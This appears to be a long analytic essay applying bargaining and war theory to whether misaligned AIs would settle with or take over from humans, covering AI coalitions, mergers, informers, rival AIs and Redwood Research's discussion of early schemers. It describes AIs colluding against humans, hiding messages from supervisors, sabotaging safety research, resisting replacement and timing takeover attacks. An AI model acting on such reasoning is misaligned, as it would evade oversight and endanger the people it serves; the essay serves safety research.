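The removal of the Cherokees is one of Assadi's main examples. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to get Native Americans to adopt modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could take the rest. The Cherokees adopted it, but Andrew Jackson's government then broke its treaties with them and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises, and the wars that followed were worse. But those tribes were outsiders, like the Cherokees. White citizens did not conclude that they would lose their own farms, and settlers on Cherokee land held it under American law. An AI deciding whether to rob humans would care about the reaction of other AIs, who correspond to the white citizens, so this case favours the view that AIs could exclude humans safely.

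Assadi finds that total expropriation is rare. Some Indian royal houses, for instance, kept their lands throughout British rule. The clearest exception he knows is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the indigenous people and removed the survivors from their land. He stresses that the technological gap was enormous, that there was no Tasmanian government to negotiate with, and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He infers that humans would be safer if AIs joined the human economy gradually. However, the Cherokees lost their land even though they had treaties and had changed their way of life to fit the American economy.

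To show how the targeted group can widen, he cites Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews as he understood the term. Niemöller became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. He had assumed he knew who would be excluded, but the regime decided that. An AI that helped others expropriate humans would face a similar risk unless it could be sure of having a say in who would be expropriated next.

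Assadi's own proposal requires a distinction of this sort. Companies would lose their ownership of AIs, but he expects their other property to remain secure, as it did for former slave owners. Abolition shows that a society can cancel some property claims without putting all the others in doubt, although ending one kind of ownership for everybody is different from taking everything one group owns.

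The argument also gives AIs much less reason to avoid partial expropriation. In the AXRP interview, Assadi calls Jefferson's half-coerced land deals economically rational but unjust, and he expects that some people will lose property in future wars and revolutions even if AIs have rights. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. Those figures don't cover a future in which AIs take most of what humans own in steps too small to alarm other AIs.

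## The view that AIs would act together against humans

Fighting humans exposes an AI to its rivals only if other AIs are ready to exploit it while it is weak. If none are, an AI that has just defeated humans is in no more danger than one that has settled with them. Its chance of keeping its holdings after a war (w) then equals its chance after a settlement (v), and the smallest share it will accept returns to the two-party figure. In the earlier example, that figure was 90.25%, which left humans at most 9.75%.

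For this to happen, the AIs have to form a single actor, which could be one AI or several that make decisions and share gains as one, so that none exploits another's weakness. One AI might get so far ahead that the others can't threaten it. Many instances of one model might pursue the same goal. AIs with different goals might agree to divide the gains, or merge. Or they might cooperate without communicating, because each can predict how the others reason. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge, but argues that this uncertainty alone counts against any plan that relies on AIs struggling to coordinate.

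### One AI far ahead of the others

An AI with no serious competitor doesn't need anyone's cooperation to be safe. If it would have a 99% chance of keeping its holdings after a settlement and a 98% chance after a war, humans could obtain at most 10.7% of the prize, only slightly more than if there were no other AIs. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI could end the competition between powers for control of the future, accepts that one actor may gain a decisive advantage while the others are still negotiating.

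However, a war with humans could shrink an AI's lead over its rivals. If an AI is eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and the war stops its progress for six months while the rival keeps improving, its lead falls to two months. That might be too little to protect it, even if the original lead was enough in peacetime. Rivals could also act before the lead became decisive. *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that they would negotiate with the leader, or threaten it, while they still could.

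The chance of such a lead depends largely on how fast AI can improve AI. If Assadi is right that a software intelligence explosion has only a 5–10% chance of happening, such a lead is improbable, but people who expect an explosion have much less reason to count on rivals.

### Many instances with the same goal

Training a large model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. If every copy wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, a copy loses nothing it cares about when another copy takes its chips. *If Anyone Builds It* calls such copies pieces of the same AI because they don't seriously compete with one another.

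A shared goal gives AIs a reason to act together only if it refers to the same outcome for all of them. Two copies of an AI that each want a high reward for themselves have conflicting aims despite their identical programming, like two people who both want the last seat on a train.

Training might produce AIs that pursue reward for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's work and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is a stretch of work that receives a single score. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes models that care only about reward in the current episode from models that care about reward for a larger self, such as all instances with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It expects only the second kind to cooperate readily across instances in a takeover. The first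 kind would have to strike deals with other instances or take over within a single episode.

Some features of training encourage an AI to identify with all instances of its model. The text that models learn from usually refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name, and developers train a consistent character into all its instances. Other features encourage each instance to identify only with itself. In a method called confessions, a model has to report honestly, in a separately scored episode, on what it did in an earlier one. An instance that covers for the earlier one, so that developers won't fix a loophole, lowers its own score. So does an instance that neglects its own part of shared code to help the others. Training then tends to weaken the motive to help other instances, unless the model understands what is happening and hides the motive until training ends.

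For near-future models that pursue reward, the essay tentatively puts 55% on narrow motives and 45% on broad ones, with the 45% split between models that would hide the broader motive during training (25%) and models that would not (20%). So even identical copies might be rivals slightly more often than not. But the estimate doesn't cover AIs with other goals, and the essay warns that narrow motives could broaden after training, for instance through notes that instances leave for one another.

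An AI's individual actions could also be selfish. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an AI in which each action is "terminally allied" only with itself, meaning that it works unconditionally for its own score and not for that of later actions in the same episode. In principle, such an AI could be at odds with itself from one step to the next. But selfish instances can still make deals, and Redwood Research considers the arguments that such AIs would struggle to collude very fragile.

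Models from different developers might share goals too. A failed training run is expensive, so developers have reason to copy methods that worked elsewhere. A misaligned model that helps to train its successor could also pass its goals on. But similar methods needn't produce the same goals. Developers train copies of a model further for different customers and tasks, and small differences in the data might change each copy's goals. Humans have nearly identical genes and still disagree about what matters. Further training of a very capable model might mostly specify its task without changing its goals, in which case the copies would stay allied.

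### Dividing the gains or merging

AIs with different goals could still agree to defeat humans and divide what they win. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies choosing between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with the other side hiding information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers to serve the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, because two AIs could create a third to act for both. They could build their goals into it from the start, so they wouldn't have to motivate it the way a merged company has to motivate its managers.

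*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on LessWrong, describes how misaligned AIs might merge. Each AI works out how to specify its values precisely. Together they build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, and they give it all their resources. They probably couldn't do this while humans were watching, but each would know that a fair division was possible once humans were gone. Humans couldn't join because they don't know how to specify their own values or check whether a successor has them. If they did, they would already have built an aligned AI.

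A merger would also remove the protection that humans might otherwise get from laws that AIs keep among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country, who mainly need its people to respect their property. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* objects that merged AIs would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans would have no such laws to protect them. It adds that an AI which lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. A merger might therefore leave out human-aligned AIs, which would still be rivals to the merged AI but at a disadvantage because they couldn't merge.

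A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of two AIs' goals may devote everything to one of them. Suppose AIs A and B each value resources in proportion to how much they get, and the successor gives A's goal a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Each unit of resources adds more to the total when it goes to A's goal, so the successor would devote everything to that goal. B would never agree to this. The AIs would have to fix each one's share in advance, or draw lots for whose goal the successor pursues.

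Two AIs with incompatible goals can still use a lottery to avoid a fight. If A would win a fight with B 60% of the time, and the fight would destroy 20% of what they hold, then fighting is worth 48% of the total to A and 32% to B. A lottery that gives everything to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4 is worth 60% and 40%, so both prefer it. *Freeing Thucydides* concludes that conflicting goals mostly don't prevent rational agents from making a deal. The exception is an agent that values another's losses for their own sake, because it counts some of the destruction as a gain.

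But if B loses the draw, it has no reason to accept the result, because honouring it leaves B with nothing and fighting is still worth 32%. Before the draw, the AIs would have to hand control of their weapons to something they both trust to carry out the result, which is why the joint successor matters so much to this route. Without joint control of the weapons, each AI in a coalition against humans might break the agreement when it gets the chance, which is the same problem that makes it hard for humans and an AI to settle.

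### Whether AIs could trust a joint successor

*Freeing Thucydides* points out that people within a state can make binding contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. States have occasionally created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated. No global institution has ever been trustworthy enough for rival powers to give it their weapons, but an AI that reliably followed fixed rules might be. The rivals could train it together, inspect one another's weights, or keep those weights in joint custody. They could also start with small agreements and extend them.

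The essay is mainly about human leaders who let AIs negotiate for them. This works only if the AIs can construct a deal and the humans trust them. A coalition of AIs against humans would need only the ability to construct a deal. But according to the essay, any settlement is likely to serve whoever holds power when the parties make it, which could include humans who still have enough force to be worth making concessions to.

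Inspection might be much harder than this suggests. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) doubts that future AIs will have explicit utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) that two AIs could add together. It compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to cooperate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Neither AI would learn much without far better ways of interpreting neural networks. The AIs may develop these themselves, but until they do, a merger is no easier for them than for people.

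*A Common-Sense Case* concedes that each AI could also try to tamper with the successor to make it favour that AI's own values. But it argues that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as treaties, and that cryptography might let the AIs approve the successor only if it had the values they agreed on. *Freeing Thucydides* makes the more modest claim that the parties need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative.

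In the example above, B can expect 40% from an honest deal and 32% from a fight. If a dishonest deal would leave it with nothing, B should still accept if the chance of being cheated is below 20%. The limit is the same for A, and it equals the share that a fight would destroy. So AIs that would destroy much of what they hold by fighting need only rough verification. If one could defeat the other with only 2% of their holdings destroyed, each would have to be at least 98% sure that the deal was honest.

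### When bargains between AIs break down

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sets out the conditions under which rational AIs would still fight when all of them would have preferred to avoid it. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. Two of the conditions, private information and the inability to commit, come from Fearon.

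AIs may have better remedies for these problems than states do. To prove its strength without revealing a weakness that would let the other side win, each AI could make a copy of itself. The copies could inspect each other and send back only the facts needed to reach a bargain. AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton relies on a proof that there is always an arrangement that avoids a wasteful fight if agents can make their disclosures and commitments conditional on each other's.

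These remedies might arrive too late. AIs might be able to start a destructive war well before they can inspect other minds or design successors, and early systems may then be little better than humans at solving such problems. Even AIs that could make themselves transparent might choose not to if the work was slow and a rival would use the time to get ahead. Some facts may also be too complex to disclose. If learning how willing an AI is to fight requires running computationally intensive simulations of it in many situations, it may be impossible to check what it reveals.

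Miscoordination, Clifton's third condition, can occur even with perfect transparency. Suppose two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of the spoils and fighting anyone who offers less. Each makes this commitment before learning what the other will demand, perhaps expecting it to give way. The demands add up to 120%, and both commitments are binding, so the AIs fight. Better commitment technology makes this problem worse because neither AI can back down. The AIs could reduce the danger by including a fallback in their commitments, such as a second round of bargaining if their first demands clash, but the same problem can recur in that round.

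The last possibility is that one AI doesn't mind fighting. It might enjoy harming its opponent, or prefer endless punishment to a settlement it dislikes. Clifton finds the extreme versions unlikely but thinks training could produce milder ones. If developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can do well by lowering an opponent's score, even if this also lowers its own somewhat.

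Clifton's question about timing also applies to AI coalitions against humans, though Clifton wasn't writing about them. AIs that would lose little by waiting could postpone an attack until they had a reliable way to share the gains. An early attack would probably come while the AIs still had little insight into one another's intentions, and each would have to consider what the others might do afterwards.

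### Allying without communicating

Humans could try to prevent a coalition by stopping AIs from negotiating at all. *A Common-Sense Case* sets out an argument that this would fail against superintelligent AIs:

1. For any goal and situation, some action is the best one. Better reasoning means predicting more accurately which action that is.
2. There is only one truth to predict, so reasoners become more alike as they improve. Superintelligent AIs would therefore reason more alike than humans do.
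3. Each AI can predict the others by examining its own reasoning. Whatever it decides, it can expect AIs in the same position to decide too.
4. All the AIs would gain if they attacked humans together and then divided the proceeds honestly.
5. An AI that plans to betray its partners must expect them to be planning the same. If it decides to cooperate and share honestly, it can expect them to do that.
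6. Each therefore cooperates, although they have never discussed it.

The deal leaves humans out because humans and AIs can't predict each other in this way. The essay compares the AIs to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without agreeing on one. A third suspect, whom they know less well, tells a different story and looks like the liar, even though the two had nothing against him.

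The argument needs the AIs to be very similar, though they don't have to be identical. Suppose two AIs defeat humans. If both share honestly, each gets 45% of the prize, and if both turn on each other, each gets 30% after the damage. An AI that betrays an honest partner gets 80% and leaves the partner with 5%. If the partner's choice were independent of its own, the AI would do better by betraying, whatever the partner did. Let c be the chance that the partner makes the same choice. Sharing is then worth 45c + 5(1 − c), and betrayal is worth 30c + 80(1 − c), so sharing is better if c is above about 83%. It would be hard for an AI that can't inspect its partner to be that confident, and the AI would also have to accept that its own choice is good evidence of its partner's.

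The fact that two AIs reason similarly doesn't settle how they should divide the gains either. An AI with 70% of the computing power might think shares should be proportional to computing power, while its partner thinks they should be equal. Both could be excellent reasoners and understand each other's position perfectly. Step 4 assumes there is only one honest division, but there may be many, and the two AIs would prefer different ones.

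A commenter on the essay argues that good engineering would prevent the problem. Software services commonly receive a short request, answer it and erase all memory of it. An AI that worked like this would judge a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would also have no spare computing time for considering deals. This design would help with AIs that do short, separate jobs, but less with instances that work together on long projects, because their shared files give them a memory and a way to communicate.

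### Why faster talkers might cut humans out

*A Common-Sense Case* regards the prediction argument as plausible but unnecessary. Its own case requires only that AIs communicate with one another faster and more precisely than they do with humans. The essay illustrates it with a tribe that lives on land two industrial nations want to colonise:

1. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection.
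2. The offer is sensible, and the nation seriously considers it.
3. Before its next meeting with the tribe, that nation holds many meetings with its enemy. They are also negotiating over territory and trade, and it hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in those talks.
4. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable.
5. Once the enemy has understood the plan, it makes a counter-offer worth more than anything the tribe could give.
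6. The nations make a deal at the tribe's expense, although neither has become any more loyal to the other.

Each round of negotiation gives the participants a chance to protect their interests, and AIs could hold many rounds for every one that included humans. Even under supervision, they might negotiate through messages hidden in odd phrasing or programming habits that only another superintelligence would notice. Humans would also have little to offer. In the essay's example, they offer an AI a couple of extra paperclips while other AIs are discussing how to divide the galaxy.

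Commenters dispute the history. Colonial powers competed and fought with one another, and local peoples took different sides. One commenter thinks the Cherokees fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock partly because they chose different allies. The essay's author replied by asking how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. The commenter answered that they had claimed only that outcomes varied greatly, not that this generally happened.

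The case that AIs would act together is a strong objection to plans in which humans try to outwit several AIs by setting them against one another. The argument from exposure doesn't require humans to do that, because an AI that fears what other AIs would do after a war will make concessions even to humans who negotiate badly. Fast communication between AIs removes that fear only if it produces an agreement they will keep. A promised share of the galaxy is worth little to an AI that expects its partner to take it back.

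### Informers

A coalition also has to stay secret, or at least united, until it attacks. Dictators survive partly because people who hear of a planned coup may report it, and an AI invited to a conspiracy could do the same. If ten AIs conspire and each has an independent 5% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Humans could raise those chances by offering rewards for information. If ten equal AIs expected to gain 90.25% of the prize between them, each would expect about 9%, so any of them would do better by informing first for a reward of 10% than by joining the attack. If each also feared its partners, with w at 0.7 and v at 0.9, a reward of about 7% would be enough. Exposure therefore reduces the reward needed to attract an informer, as well as making settlements more generous.

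The reward humans promise an informer has to be credible, and the informer has to survive. Humans who could barely resist ten AIs might be unable to protect one of them from the other nine, which would lower its v. The conspirators could also offer the informer more than humans do, as the colonial powers did in the story. If humans asked one AI to look for hidden messages among the others, *A Common-Sense Case* suggests that the first message it found might be a convincing argument for joining them. Humans would also have trouble telling a real informer from an AI falsely accusing its competitors.

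The 40% figure assumes that the ten AIs decide independently whether to inform. If they all reason alike, either all of them inform or none does, and the chance of a leak falls towards 5%, the chance for a single AI. A leak would therefore be more likely among a mixed group of AIs than among copies of one model.

### Coalitions that end with victory

A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* argues that misaligned AIs might form a coalition of necessity and fall out afterwards, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did almost as soon as they had defeated Germany. The commenter also expects AIs that are at least partly aligned to form an opposing coalition around human interests, so the attackers would face rivals both inside and outside their own group.

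A coalition that lasts only until victory makes an attack more likely to succeed but leaves its members exposed to attack by one another afterwards. Suppose joining forces raises the chance of defeating humans from 95% to 99%, and a member has a 90% chance of keeping its share after a settlement. The table compares an AI that attacks alone with members of the two kinds of coalition. For coalitions, the third column shows the smallest combined share the members would accept.

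| Attackers | Chance of keeping holdings after winning (w) | Smallest share they accept | Most humans could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, with rivals waiting | 0.7 | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Coalition that breaks up after victory | 0.7 | 73.2% | 26.9% |
| Coalition that lasts | 0.9 | 94.05% | 5.95% |

Humans lose about three percentage points to the temporary coalition and nearly 24 to the lasting one. So an AI that expects help only with the fighting still has most of its original reason to settle. It might even have more reason, if its partners would use the war to acquire weapons and learn its weaknesses. But allies who fall out don't always fight. The Western powers and the Soviet Union never went to war directly, and an AI that expected a similar standoff might think its w was not much below its v.

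A lasting coalition protects its members from rivals only if it includes every AI that could exploit their losses. If it left out one strong developer's system, or a human-aligned AI that couldn't merge, that outsider could exploit the coalition's losses just as it could exploit a single AI's.

*A Common-Sense Case* suggests that the AIs could make their pact binding only after removing humans. If so, victory would make them safer than a settlement would. With w at 0.95 and v at 0.9, an AI with a 95% chance of winning would demand 95.26% of the prize, but humans would concede at most 95.25%, so there would be no settlement that both sides preferred to war.

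## The view that rivals make war more likely

An AI with few chips and power stations of its own may be unable to hold out against other AIs, and humans own most of what it lacks. It stays weak if it settles and humans keep those resources, but if it defeats humans, it can take them and use them against its rivals. Its chance of keeping its holdings is then higher after a war (w) than after a settlement (v), so having rivals gives it a reason to attack.

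Suppose w is 0.95 and v is 0.8. If the AI again has a 95% chance of victory and war destroys 5% of the prize, it would accept no less than 0.9025 × 0.95/0.8, or about 107% of the prize, so no settlement is possible. A much smaller gap also rules out a settlement. Humans would concede at most 95.25% of the prize, and the AI's minimum exceeds that once w is about 5.5% higher than v.

More destructive wars leave more room for a deal. With w at 0.95 and v at 0.8, a bargaining range reappears if war would destroy at least 15% of the prize. So this reason for war is strongest when humans can do little damage.

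### Resources that humans could hand over

The figure of 107% is calculated with v fixed at 0.8, however much the AI receives. But if the AI needs chips and electricity to protect itself, humans could include them in the settlement. Then v might rise steadily with the AI's share, from 0.7 if it receives almost nothing to 0.95 if it receives everything. In that case, a share of about 92.2% would be worth as much to the AI as war, which is still worth 85.7% of the prize to it. Humans would accept this settlement, which would avoid war but leave them at most 7.8%, less than the 9.75% they could obtain if the AI had no rivals.

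*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1997) deals with this kind of dispute. Its example is territory, which can make a state richer now and stronger in the next dispute. Chips can also strengthen whoever holds them, so humans might refuse to hand them over to an AI for the same reason they might refuse it the right to improve itself.

Some of what makes victory valuable to an AI can't be transferred. An AI that mainly fears its successors gains little from extra chips. If it doubts that humans would keep to limits on training, v stays low and only victory removes the threat.

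### Defeating humans to prepare for a rival

*Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* (Nakao 2020) models a state between two enemies that are too far apart to fight each other. If the result on one front has no effect on the other, the state settles with both enemies. War becomes possible when a victory on one front frees forces for the other.

Put the AI in the middle, with humans on one side and a rival AI on the other, and suppose that:

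- the AI has a 50% chance of beating the rival if it leaves humans alone;
- that chance rises to 60% if it defeats humans first, and drops to 20% if it loses to them;
- it has a 95% chance of defeating humans.

If it attacks humans first, its overall chance against the rival is 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58%, a gain of eight points. In Nakao's model, the state in the middle can get its war by making an offer it knows the weaker enemy will refuse. It gives something up by doing so, because it makes the offers and could have kept everything that peace would have saved. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if the war's total cost to both sides is small compared with what is at stake on the other front. If the war with humans has a 90% chance of ending before bargaining with the rival begins, the cost has to be below 0.08 × 0.9, or 7.2% of what the AI and its rival are disputing. (This uses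 a simplified version of the model, in which every cost of fighting within a certain range is equally likely for the second enemy.)

An AI far stronger than humans could easily meet that condition. It expects to lose little in a war with humans, and most of what it cares about may depend on the contest with other AIs. Humans would be an obstacle even if it wanted little of what they had.

The result depends on the rival being slow. In another version of the model, the rival can attack during the first war. With the numbers above, it has a 50% chance of winning if it attacks while the AI is fighting humans. If it waits for that war to end, its chance is 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%. So it attacks at once, whether or not it cares about humans. An AI that foresaw this would lose its reason for attacking humans first, and war might again leave it more exposed than a settlement would.

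Nakao compares the first pattern to Germany in 1914, which hoped to defeat France before Russia was ready to fight, and the second to Russia's challenge to Napoleon while French forces were tied down in Spain. By his count, the state in the middle won only three of eight major two-front wars. That probably understates how well the strategy works, because a war isn't counted as two-front if the state beats one enemy before the other can act. AIs might also mobilise in hours rather than weeks, but that would speed up the rival's response as much as the attack.

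### Three parties and one policy

In the arguments so far, war happens because fighting improves the AI's position for a later contest. The political scientist Gallop (2016) argues in *More dangerous than dyads* that three parties can end up at war even without such a contest, and even if they know each other's strength and can make binding agreements. The argument therefore doesn't rely on either of Fearon's main explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit.

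In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a single policy, represented as a point on a line. Each has an ideal point and loses more the further the outcome is from it. A state that wins a war sets the policy at its own ideal point, and every participant suffers some loss from the fighting. The states first receive an offer, which Gallop selects to make peace as likely as possible. Each then accepts it or attacks one of the others. If two fight, the third can join or stay out.

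The policy could be how freely anyone may train new AI models, from 0 (a complete ban) to 1 (no limits). A misaligned AI that fears successors wants 0, humans want 0.5, and a rival AI that expects to gain from further training wants 1. All three are equally strong, and war lowers each participant's payoff by 0.1.

1. If the misaligned AI attacks humans and the rival stays out, it has an even chance of getting 0 or 0.5. On average the outcome is 0.25 away from its ideal, and the war costs 0.1, so it accepts any policy up to 0.35.
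2. If the rival attacks humans and the misaligned AI stays out, the same calculation applies from the other end. The rival accepts only policies from 0.65 up.
3. No policy is both below 0.35 and above 0.65, so at least one of the AIs would rather fight humans than accept any given offer.

Any two of the three could reach an agreement if the third were absent. The misaligned AI and humans would settle between 0.15 and 0.35, and the two AIs between 0.4 and 0.6. But with all three present, each AI has a second possible opponent. An AI that dislikes an offer can attack humans. It would lose less if defeated by humans than by the other AI, because humans' position is closer to its own.

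Whether this leads to war depends on whether the rival would join. If the misaligned AI fought humans alone, the policy would be 0 or 0.5, which is on average 0.75 away from the rival's ideal. If the rival joined, each of the three would have a one-in-three chance of setting the policy, and the average distance would fall to 0.5. This 0.25 improvement exceeds the cost of 0.1, so the rival joins. The misaligned AI would then be starting a three-way war, which makes it willing to accept more.

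| Party | Ideal policy | Accepts if the third party would stay out | Accepts if the third party would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 0 | 0 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Humans | 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Rival AI | 1 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |

Anything from 0.4 to 0.6 is now acceptable to all three. In this case, the rival's involvement in the dispute rules out every peaceful outcome, but its readiness to fight makes some of them possible again.

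Deterrence can also fail. In one of Gallop's examples, the middle party is three times as strong as either of the others, has its ideal at 0.1, and would lose 0.5 by fighting. The party at 0 then accepts at most 0.36, even if it expects the party at 1 to join any war it starts. The party at 1 accepts no less than 0.4, because it can attack the party at 0 without the middle party stepping in, so no settlement is acceptable to both. If humans were the middle party, they would almost agree with the AI at 0 but would not help it, because they would lose too much in a war. The most likely war would be between the two AIs, with humans staying out.

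Gallop ran the model with about 6.9 million combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs to see how common such cases are. Just over 1% of the combinations (75,051) led to war. War was more frequent when the parties' ideal points were further apart and less frequent when their strengths were unequal. The 1% is not an estimate of how often real disputes lead to war, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice.

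He also considers alliances whose members fight better together than separately. If this advantage is large enough, war becomes less likely, but the wars that do occur involve more parties. Uncertainty can also make war less likely, although it usually makes war more likely in the two-party model. If the AI overestimates the chance that a rival will join, it may accept a policy it would reject if it knew the true chance.

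### Disputes with more than two parties

Gallop uses a data set of real confrontations in which states threatened or used force against one another. Confrontations with two participants escalated to war with probability 0.02, compared with 0.15 for those with more than two and about 0.1 for those with exactly three.

One would expect this if extra parties made peace harder to reach, but also if they made no difference. Other states are more likely to get involved when a dispute is serious, and a dispute that has already turned into a war can draw in neighbours. The comparison would be stronger evidence if it covered disputes that were equally dangerous at the start and followed what happened as outsiders entered some of them.

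### When the parties can divide the prize

A policy on training applies to everyone, whereas chips, land and electricity can be divided, so that more for one party means less for another. Gallop says that his result does not extend to disputes purely about dividing such a good. With complete information and binding agreements, three parties can always find a division that they all prefer to war. The manuscript has a slip here that makes it appear to claim the reverse, but Gallop's dissertation, *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (2015), confirms the intended meaning. It finds that disputes over territory are significantly more peaceful than disputes over policy when more than two states are involved.

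The model in Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* (2014) also has three players with complete information who bargain only once. They always avoid war, though the threat of it affects which alliances they form. A third party therefore isn't enough to cause war by itself. Gallop notes that the economist Debraj Ray drew the opposite distinction in a 2009 working paper on how costly conflicts begin, which found conflict more likely over goods that people can be excluded from than over public goods.

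A divisible prize can lead to war if parties can gang up. Suppose any two of three equal parties could certainly defeat the third, losing 10% of the prize in the fighting. Each pair could then get 90% by attacking. A settlement would have to give every pair at least 90% to prevent this, which would take 135% of the prize. If two attackers won only two-thirds of the time, each pair could expect 60% from fighting, and an equal three-way split would satisfy everyone. So a fair division can prevent war as long as alliances don't make victory much more likely than their members' strength would suggest.

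Humans and AIs would probably have disputes of both kinds. They could divide computing power, but a ban on training new models, or a requirement that humans monitor every AI, would affect all of them. Resources could sometimes compensate a party for a rule it disliked. For instance, an AI that had to accept some new training might ask for more chips to defend itself. Gallop's result is a greater worry when no such compensation would be enough.

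### Outsiders who want a war

If fighting humans would make an AI easier to rob, a rival that hopes to rob it has a reason to start the fight. Take the earlier case in which w is 0.7 and v is 0.9, and suppose that a rival gets whatever the AI loses. After a settlement that gives the AI 80% of the prize, the rival can expect 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the prize. After a war, it can expect 0.9025 × 0.3, or about 27%. The AI's greater vulnerability after a war gives it a reason to settle, but it also gives the rival a reason to prevent a settlement, because the rival can expect about 19 percentage points more of the prize from a war.

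A rival AI might forge evidence that one side was about to attack, or carry out an attack that looked like the other side's work. It could also reveal something true, such as a plan the misaligned AI had made in case talks failed. Humans who can't read an AI's intentions would find such evidence hard to assess, and they might have little time. The misaligned AI may be better at spotting a forgery, but it would still have to convince humans, who know that it has reason to deny even true accusations.

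The AI and humans could try to pay the rival to leave them alone. Suppose it can start a war whenever it likes, and that everyone would keep to a three-way deal. Each party must then get at least what it expects from war:

1. The AI expects 0.9025 × 0.7, or about 63.2% of the prize.
2. The rival expects about 27.1%.
3. Humans expect 4.75%, assuming the rival does not threaten them.
4. These add up to 95%. The remaining 5% is what the war would destroy, and it is all that the three can bargain over.

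Humans could get at most 4.75% + 5% = 9.75%, the same as if the AI had no rivals. They could not get the 29.8% that the AI's exposure seemed to make available, because the extra 20 points came from keeping the rival from profiting. Humans can benefit from the AI's exposure only to the extent that they and the AI can stop the rival from causing a war.

An outsider may also wreck a settlement whose terms threaten it. Gallop points to Pakistan, which faced attacks by the Pakistani Taliban if it cooperated with the United States and more American drone strikes if it did not. A government that promised chips to one AI might be in a similar position if another AI attacked before the chips arrived.

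Some rivals would not want a war. If victory would make the misaligned AI more secure than a settlement would, its rivals would be worse off afterwards, so they'd have reason to warn humans or help defend them. They might also turn on any AI that came close to winning. Rivals who fear the result of the war could therefore save humans from the case described at the start of this section, but rivals who expect to gain from the war would do the opposite.

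### AIs that expect to be replaced

A misaligned AI might know that its developer plans to replace it within months, probably with a more capable model. Even a new version of the same system could be a rival if its goals differ. For example, an AI that wants red paperclips gains nothing from a version that makes only blue ones.

An essay posted on an online forum gives a simple model of the resulting choice. In the model, all the AIs have incompatible goals and must eventually fight until one is left, and each is equally likely to win. An AI's chance of final success is then its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of AIs. The chance of defeating humans and the number of AIs may both grow over time.

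Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humans and is the only one of its kind. If its chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by 50%, then after five years it has a 32% chance of defeating humans, and there are about 7.6 AIs, including itself. Its chance of final success has risen to 4.2%, so it was right to wait. If instead its chance grows by 50% a year while the number of AIs doubles, then after five years it has a 7.6% chance of defeating humans, and there are 32 AIs. Its chance of final success has fallen to 0.24%, so it should have attacked on the first day, despite a 99% chance of failing.

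The starting chance does not affect that decision. An AI that begins with a 0.01% chance also does best to attack at once if rivals multiply faster than its own power grows. Weak AIs that improve slowly would attack soonest, and humans would see a series of doomed attacks. An AI could also gain time by slowing its competitors. In the essay's example, an AI arranges for a competitor to kill hundreds or thousands of people before humans defeat that competitor, so that frightened governments restrict new systems.

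The attack looks attractive in this model partly because the AI's only alternative is to wait. It can't share the gains with other AIs or bargain with humans. Allowing it to bargain with humans may reverse the conclusion. An AI with a 1% chance of success gives up very little by not attacking, so a small offer could be enough to dissuade it.

### Paying an early AI to help

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses such offers. A schemer here is an AI that strategically undermines its developers' safety work to gain power later. The essay calls a schemer early if it has at most a 1% chance of getting significant control of the future, directly or through a successor that shares its aims.

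It opens with a story set in 2028. In March, a misaligned model does most of a company's software engineering. The model would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it quietly sabotages safety research instead. In December, the company deploys a more capable model that is also misaligned, and AIs eventually take over. The early model gains from the takeover only if the later one happens to share its goals.

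Its other options are poor. It could hope that the later model has similar goals, but developers can deliberately change the training data between generations, and similar goals wouldn't help an early model that cares only about itself. It could help the later model and count on a reward, but the two can't agree on terms before the later one exists. Or it could try to pass its goals on to the later model, but it would have to do this in secret, and the company has just failed to align a model while working openly. Redwood Research compares its position to that of someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it to the army outside, and notes that such traitors have only sometimes been rewarded.

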